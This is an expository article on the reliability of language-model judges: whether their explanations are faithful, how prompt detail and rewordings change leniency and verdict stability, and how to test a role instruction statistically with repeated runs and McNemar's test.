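They estimate that short verdicts can be almost 800 times cheaper, but this assumes that the judge uses all 8,192 tokens and that reading the prompt costs nothing. If the prompt has 500 tokens, the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a written token costs four times as much as a read one, the reasoned verdict costs about eight times as much as a ten-token verdict. A 60-token reply with a brief explanation costs only 37% more than the ten-token verdict, so price is rarely a good reason to leave the explanation out.

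### Does the justification show why the judge decided?

A justification is faithful if it describes what led to the verdict. It can be sensible and even true without being faithful, just as a person can give a good argument for a decision made for other reasons. An explanation written after the verdict may still point to the same features of the answer that produced the verdict.

Badshah and Sajjad found that when GPT-3.5 judged HotpotQA answers repeatedly, its verdicts stayed the same but its explanations often cited different supporting facts. At least some of the cited facts were therefore not needed for the verdict. The explanations may still have been faithful, because an answer can be wrong for several reasons and a judge may mention a different one each time.

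Variation in a judge's explanations is harmless when only the wording changes. In an example from Badshah and Sajjad's 2024 study, the question was who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". The candidate answer was Sigmund Freud, and the reference was that nobody knows. Llama 3.1 70B rejected the answer five times, and its five explanations were worded differently but all made the same correct point about the reference.

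The Hermann Müller case is more troubling. As a judge, Mistral 7B wrote "False", then explained that Gustav Stresemann had signed the Treaty of Versailles and that Müller had been chancellor rather than foreign minister. But when Badshah and Sajjad had Mistral answer the same question as a candidate, it named Matthias Erzberger. If the model had rejected Müller because it firmly associated the treaty with Stresemann, it should have named Stresemann both times. More likely, it had no stable answer and produced a name to fit the "False" it had already written.

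A bad justification can still help a reader spot a bad verdict, even if it doesn't reveal the cause. This one never mentioned the reference answer, which shows that something went wrong, and anyone can check its claim about Stresemann.

Badshah and Sajjad found fabricated facts and circular arguments in the judges' explanations, but they read only a sample of 100 errors per judge, so the overall frequency is hard to estimate. They did not examine the explanations for correct verdicts, which may also contain fabrications that nobody notices because the verdict is right.

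Asking for quotations makes a justification easier to check. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to decide where an assistant stood on a contested topic after a five-turn conversation, and the judge had to support each verdict with evidence from the text. In one conversation about abortion, the assistant first called the topic complex, with substantial arguments on several sides, but by the fourth turn said that the public health evidence favoured decriminalisation.

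A reader can confirm that a quoted passage exists and supports the verdict. Nogueira and colleagues reasonably describe their verdicts as auditable for this reason, but the quotation may not be what led the judge to its verdict. It also doesn't show whether the judge gave proper weight to passages that support a different verdict.

Testing faithfulness requires changing something that should not matter and then reading the explanations. Feng and colleagues' experiment already contains half of such a test. Even with explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs when the answers swapped places. If the explanations for those pairs discuss only the merits of the answers, they leave out the order, which was the only thing that had changed. (Some of the inconsistency will be chance, so the test also needs repeats in the same order.)

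A developer could test a true-or-false judge's explanations by adding a confident closing sentence to 100 wrong answers. Suppose the judge then accepts 20 more of them, well above the change expected from rerunning the original prompt, and none of the 20 explanations mentions the added sentence. The explanations would omit what changed the verdicts, even if they sounded reasonable.

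## Short instructions, detailed criteria and rewordings

Developers who are unhappy with a judge's verdicts often add to its prompt. New criteria can change which answers count as correct, so some verdicts should change. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning should not affect the verdicts, but sometimes it does.

### Adding a definition of truth

In their 2024 study, Badshah and Sajjad wrote a detailed version of their true-or-false template. It kept the impartial-judge role and the request for an explanation, and added a definition of truth from the TruthfulQA data set. An answer counted as true if it described "the literal truth about the real world", so claims that hold only within a belief system, such as astrology, counted as false. Two other variants, called open and close, dropped the request for an explanation.

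The three judges applied each prompt to the same 100 TruthfulQA answers by Mistral 7B. People accepted 60 of the answers.

| Prompt | Explanation | Pass rate (majority of judges) | Kappa with people, single judges | Kappa with people, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main template | Yes | 58% | 0.68–0.77 | 0.79 |
| Detailed | Yes | 61% | 0.56–0.66 | 0.73 |
| Open | No | 68% | 0.58–0.66 | 0.66 |
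| Close | No | 62% | 0.69–0.71 | 0.79 |

The detailed prompt differs from the main prompt only by including the definition, which lowered all three judges' agreement with people. The largest drop was Mistral 7B's, from 0.72 to 0.56, or about eight more wrong verdicts. The judges also agreed less with one another, with unanimous verdicts on 65% of the answers, down from 72%.

The definition may have made the judgments worse because it encourages the judge to decide for itself what is literally true, when its task is to compare the answer with the reference. The result comes from 100 answers by one model, so it is only weak evidence that extra criteria can make judgments worse.

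### Detailed criteria on 600 hard questions

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a far larger test on current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Ten reasoning models, given the reference answers, then judged each answer true or false.

Every judge used three prompts. The base prompt gives a minimal instruction, and the short prompt has fuller instructions and four worked examples. The long prompt adds principles of evaluation, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each judge also ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes 60 combinations of judge, prompt and effort level, and 36,000 verdicts.

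Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. What changed was the kind of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers accepted, as opposed to right answers rejected. The table gives the totals for each prompt over 12,000 verdicts, with the error counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency |
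|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Leniency, which is a share of a small number of errors, fell by 28.9 percentage points from the base prompt to the long one. The long prompt prevented 81 false acceptances and added 150 false rejections, which together lower the pass rate by only 1.9 points. That difference matters when comparing two models a point apart, but not when roughly estimating a model's accuracy.

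Changing the judge model mattered more. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a gap of 56.1 points. Three judges illustrate what the measure captures and what it misses, each with 3,600 verdicts:

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 41.1% |
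| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | 43.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate was 6.4 points higher than Terra's on the same answers. Gemini may have favoured the answers because they came from a related model, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect, but with only one candidate model they could not check whether it was equally lenient with other models' answers. Terra and gpt-oss have nearly the same leniency, but Terra made more than twice as many errors of both kinds, so the two error counts are more useful than leniency alone.

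### A stricter standard

Under the long prompt, the judge had to check that the reasoning was sound and treat a response with even one critical error as false, however plausible its final answer looked. With only a minimal instruction, a judge could reasonably accept any answer whose final value matched the reference. The two judges could therefore disagree about an answer that reaches the right number by a faulty argument, even though both followed their instructions.

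This probably explains why the effect was so uneven. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 errors in 1,200 verdicts with the base prompt and 76 with the long one. Its false rejections rose from 4 to 54, while its false acceptances went from 19 to 22. GPT-5.6 Terra's errors rose from 31 to 78, and the entire increase was in false rejections. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been accepting too much, improved from 76 errors to 63. Nine of the ten models became stricter overall, and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed.

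The result fits Habibullah and colleagues' finding that scoring rules change a judge's marks more than a harsh-sounding role does. The printed prompts suggest that the more detailed versions also added a role, because the short and long examples begin by telling the model that it is an evaluator and the base example does not. That role is bland and doesn't mention impartiality, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the change. But the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rules or the worked examples.

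### When the judges supply the correct labels

The 96.5% should be interpreted with some care because the judges' own verdicts determined most of the correct labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict on an answer as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations gave it. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, 429 of them unanimously. They resolved the other 47 by hand.

On the unanimous answers every judge is right by definition, and on the other 124 answers settled by vote the average accuracy cannot be below 90%. Average accuracy over the whole set therefore could not have come out below

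$$\frac{429 + 0.9 \times 124}{600} = 90.1\%$$

even if every judge had been wrong on all 47 remaining answers. On those 47, the only ones with independent labels, accuracy was 64.4%. That figure is too pessimistic as an overall estimate, since these were the answers on which the judges disagreed most. Comparing an answer with a reference is also fairly easy for strong models, so there may be few shared mistakes among the 553. But the method would count every one of them as a correct verdict.

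The labels matter even more when comparing prompts. On the 124 nearly unanimous answers, which were labelled by the judges' vote, errors rose from 47 with the base prompt to 159 with the long one, out of 2,480 verdicts per prompt, so accuracy fell by about 4.5 points. On the 47 answers labelled by a person, errors fell from 359 to 316 out of 940 verdicts per prompt, and accuracy rose by about 4.5 points.

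Two thirds of the votes came from the base and short prompts. If the long prompt caught flaws that the other prompts missed, the vote would count those catches as errors. This possibility weakens Vaugrante and Hagendorff's advice to prefer minimal prompts, but it doesn't show that the long prompt was better, because the hand-labelled set is small and the differences in accuracy between prompts on that set were not statistically significant. A developer who cares about the reasoning has to say so in the prompt, and needs labels from people who applied the same rule.

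### Less reasoning, almost the same verdicts

Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4% and leniency from 69.2% to 66.9%, but neither change was significant. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became more consistent with more reasoning effort, but their task was to compare pairs of answers without a reference, which requires more reasoning.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not run any combination twice, so they have no direct measure of how often a judge contradicts itself. Changing the reasoning effort had no systematic effect but still altered 2.0% of verdicts. Switching from the base prompt to the long one altered 3.1%. Much of that 3.1% might therefore have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

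2.5% of verdicts went from true to false, and only 0.6% went from false to true. Chance should change verdicts in both directions about equally often, so this imbalance is much better evidence of an effect than the total number of changes.

### Toxicity ratings

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate sentences for toxicity and sentiment, using the same three levels of prompt detail and four numerical scales. Fifteen people had rated each of the 521 toxicity sentences from 1 to 7, and ten people had rated each of the 501 sentiment sentences on the same scale. The errors in the table are average distances from the mean human rating, in points on that 1-to-7 scale. Alpha is Krippendorff's measure of agreement, which has a maximum of 1.

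| Prompt | Toxicity, average error | Toxicity, alpha with people | Sentiment, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.68 | 0.910 | 0.39 |
| Short | 0.64 | 0.916 | 0.37 |
| Long | 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.36 |

Detailed instructions helped with toxicity but made almost no difference to sentiment, where alpha was about 0.96 with every prompt. The human raters had also agreed less about toxicity (alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86). It makes sense that detailed instructions help most when a short one, such as "rate how toxic this is", leaves the most room for interpretation.

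Part of the improvement came from a single scale, which ran from −3 to 3. The judges' average scores on it were off by 0.31 points, mostly too high, probably because zero looks like "neutral" rather than the middle of a range that starts at "not toxic". The long prompt explained the points of the scale and reduced this error. Between the base and long prompts, the average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 when that scale is left out.

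The examples probably helped too. Their scores came from the same pool of annotators that set the standard for the test, so the judge could learn how those people used the numbers. However, the short prompt's three examples brought only a small gain, and the long prompt added both more examples and a description of the scale. As with the true-or-false task, we can't tell how much the examples contributed. Zheng and colleagues' earlier test with GPT-4 isolates the effect of examples better because it added three worked examples to an otherwise unchanged prompt.

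Even with the base prompt, the judges' ratings were closer to people's than those of two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, whose average errors were 1.31 and 0.97. The comparison is a little unfair to Perspective API, because it gives the probability that a text is toxic, which the researchers converted to a severity scale.

### One word, or one more run

Badshah and Sajjad's close prompt is their open prompt with the word "only" added, but the majority pass rate was 62% with the close prompt and 68% with the open one. They report no repeated runs of either prompt, so some or all of the difference could be noise.

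Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, deal with this by running each prompt twice. Every item goes to the judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the judge's self-agreement with each wording, and $C$ its agreement between the two. The wording effect is

$$W = \frac{S_A + S_B}{2} - C$$

If a judge repeats 96% of its verdicts with either wording and gives the same verdict across the wordings 90% of the time, the wording effect is 6 percentage points. The other 4 points of disagreement would have occurred without any rewording. (Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their effects are negative.)

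### Twenty-five judges and four tasks

The *JudgeSense* benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, and 25 judges took part, all but one at temperature zero. In the factuality task, for example, one prompt asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and another asks whether the statement is accurate. Both want a one-word answer. The table leaves out any judge whose self-agreement on a task was below 90%, and gives the wording effects in percentage points:

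| Task | Verdict | Judges | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 to 14.0 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 24 | 3.4 | −0.8 to 11.4 |
| Which response is better | A or B | 20 | 4.5 | 0.0 to 13.1 |
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 | 6.2 to 33.2 |

Coherence stands out, but it is scored on a five-point scale, which offers many more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average effect fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the remaining disagreements on the full scale were by a single point.

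Factuality is the closest of the four tasks to a true-or-false judge prompt. On average, an apparently harmless rewording changed about six more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt would. The effect was much smaller for some recent models, at 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 10.0 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Model size was a poor predictor of stability. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model was no more stable on factuality than the 14-billion-parameter one.

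Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by developer before testing whether the averages exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important. Factuality and coherence passed. The other two tasks also averaged above 2 points, but they failed the test because the judges varied too much. The researchers chose the 2-point threshold after seeing some results, which makes these tests less convincing.

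The benchmark doesn't test the effect of roles, since none of its 20 prompts assigns one. The judges also had no reference answer in the factuality task. A reference should make the wording matter less, but that is a guess.

### Did the rewording keep the meaning?

A wording effect counts as a fault in the judge only if the two prompts mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked automatically that paired prompts required the same labels and that "yes" meant the same thing in both. For this release, no person or independent model checked whether the pairs were equivalent. A careful reader could take one factuality prompt, "Fact-check the statement below", as a request for more scrutiny than "Is the following statement accurate?" Some of the measured effect may therefore be a reasonable response to a different request.

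An earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn because of a scoring mistake. One prompt asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, while for the other prompt "yes" meant the same thing. The scoring program compared only the words, so it counted a judge that answered both prompts correctly as contradicting itself. The mistake was noticed because the rate of apparent contradictions was almost the same for every judge, whereas real instability varies between models.

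### A noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting self-disagreement can make an inconsistent judge look reliable. On the coherence task, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same score across two wordings 62.8% of the time and repeated its own score 63.0% of the time when the wording stayed the same. Its wording effect is therefore 0.2 percentage points, the best result on that task, even though it changed more than a third of its scores without any change in wording. This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where self-agreement is below 90%.

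The arithmetic explains the problem. Suppose that the judge accepts a particular answer with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. Its self-agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ under the first wording and $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ under the second, and its agreement between them is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$W = (p - q)^2$$

for that answer, and the wording effect for the whole test is the average of this over all answers.

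If a rewording lowers an undecided judge's chance of accepting each answer from 60% to 40%, the pass rate falls by 20 points, but the wording effect is only 0.2², or 4 points. If the rewording turns 20% of a fully consistent judge's verdicts from true to false, the pass rate also falls by 20 points, but the wording effect is 20 points. The same change in strictness therefore produces a wording effect five times smaller in the undecided judge.

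The same thing happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time. On coherence, its self-agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its measured wording effect fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The smaller wording effect was not an improvement, because the model had also become much less consistent. A wording effect should always be reported with the self-agreement from the same run, and developers should measure both in the set-up they will use for judging.

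The wording effect also doesn't show whether a prompt raises or lowers the pass rate. Two prompts may disagree on many answers and still have the same pass rate, or have different pass rates even when the wording effect is tiny, so a test of a role needs to measure both the wording effect and the pass rate.

### "Impartial judge" against "fair and unbiased evaluator"

Yagubyan's comparison of these two prompts is more relevant to the question of roles. The majority verdict changed on two of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and three of ten for GPT-4.1-mini, with each majority taken from 20 runs.

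Yagubyan's other results allow a rough estimate of how much of this is noise. In the main experiment, the majority of 20 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. Two separate sets of 20 with the same prompt should therefore disagree in around 6% of cases, or about one change in 20. If all ten questions had been unstable ones, for which 15 verdicts gave the right majority only 90% of the time, three or four changes in 20 would be unsurprising. Five changes are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

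Even if the effect is real, the role may not have caused it, because the "fair and unbiased" prompt also added step-by-step instructions. That prompt tended to make the verdicts less consistent as well, especially on questions that were already close.

### How to test a role instruction

Testing a role properly requires no special tools, only more runs than people usually make:

1. Collect about 500 candidate answers with human labels, including plenty of wrong ones. If only 20 answers are wrong, the false acceptance rate will be too uncertain to use.
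2. Write two prompts that are identical except for the role sentence. Write a third with a neutral sentence of similar length in its place, such as a remark that the task involves reading three short texts.
3. Run each prompt at least twice on every answer, with the same model version and settings. Alternate between the prompts, so that a change on the provider's side affects them all.
4. Calculate the self-agreement for each prompt and the wording effect between them.
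5. Compare the pass rates.
6. Compare both error rates with the human labels.

The neutral sentence matters because of the *JudgeSense* results. If ordinary rewordings change 5% of verdicts, a role that changes 5% may have no more effect than another sentence would. Testing several versions of the role also helps, since a result for "impartial judge" may not hold for "fair and objective judge".

For the pass rates, the right comparison is McNemar's test, which is designed for two yes-or-no results on the same items. Suppose the first run of each prompt gives these verdicts on 500 answers:

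| | With role: true | With role: false |
|---|---|---|
| Without role: true | 288 | 22 |
| Without role: false | 8 | 182 |

The pass rate falls from 62.0% to 59.2%, or 2.8 points. The 470 unchanged verdicts reveal nothing about which prompt is stricter, so the test uses only the 30 that changed. If the role had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ verdicts turning false and $c$ turning true, the statistic is

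$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(22 - 8)^2}{22 + 8} = 6.53$$

A value this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), or 1.6% by the exact calculation, which is better for small numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the pass rate is roughly 0.7 to 4.9 points, so the role probably makes this judge stricter, but how much stricter is quite uncertain.

### What the repeats add

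Suppose that repeating either prompt changes 20 of the 500 verdicts, while switching from one prompt to the other changes 30. Self-agreement is then 96%, agreement between the prompts is 94%, and the wording effect is the difference, 2 points. Rerunning the same prompt would account for about 20 of the 30 changes.

The repeats should also change about ten verdicts in each direction. If rerunning the same prompt turned 18 verdicts false and only 2 true, something other than the role, perhaps a model update, would be making the judge stricter. The p-value of 0.01 would then not be evidence that the role had an effect.

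A noisier judge makes the same effect harder to detect. If random variation adds 15 more changes in each direction, 37 verdicts turn false and 23 turn true. The pass rate still falls by 2.8 points, but the statistic drops to 14²/60 = 3.27 and p rises to about 0.07. The remedy is to use more answers. Treating two runs on 500 answers as 1,000 separate results would be a mistake, because an answer that is unusually sensitive to the role would count twice.

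### Stricter, more accurate or more impartial

A lower pass rate does not show whether the verdicts improved. Suppose people had accepted 15 of the 22 answers whose verdicts the role changed to false, and 5 of the 8 whose verdicts it changed to true. The role would then have made 15 + 3 = 18 verdicts wrong and corrected 7 + 5 = 12. McNemar's test on these numbers gives 6²/30 = 1.2 (p ≈ 0.27). The judge became stricter, but these numbers would not be good evidence that it became better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

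Testing whether a role makes a judge more impartial requires a further comparison, because a strict judge can be just as biased as a lenient one. The judge can assess each answer with and without the confident closing sentence that can also test its explanations. If that sentence raises the pass rate by 6 points without the role and by 2 points with it, and repeated runs show that this difference is larger than the noise, the role has made the judge less susceptible to confident language. If the role lowers the pass rate by 2.8 points for both versions, the judge is stricter but just as susceptible as before.
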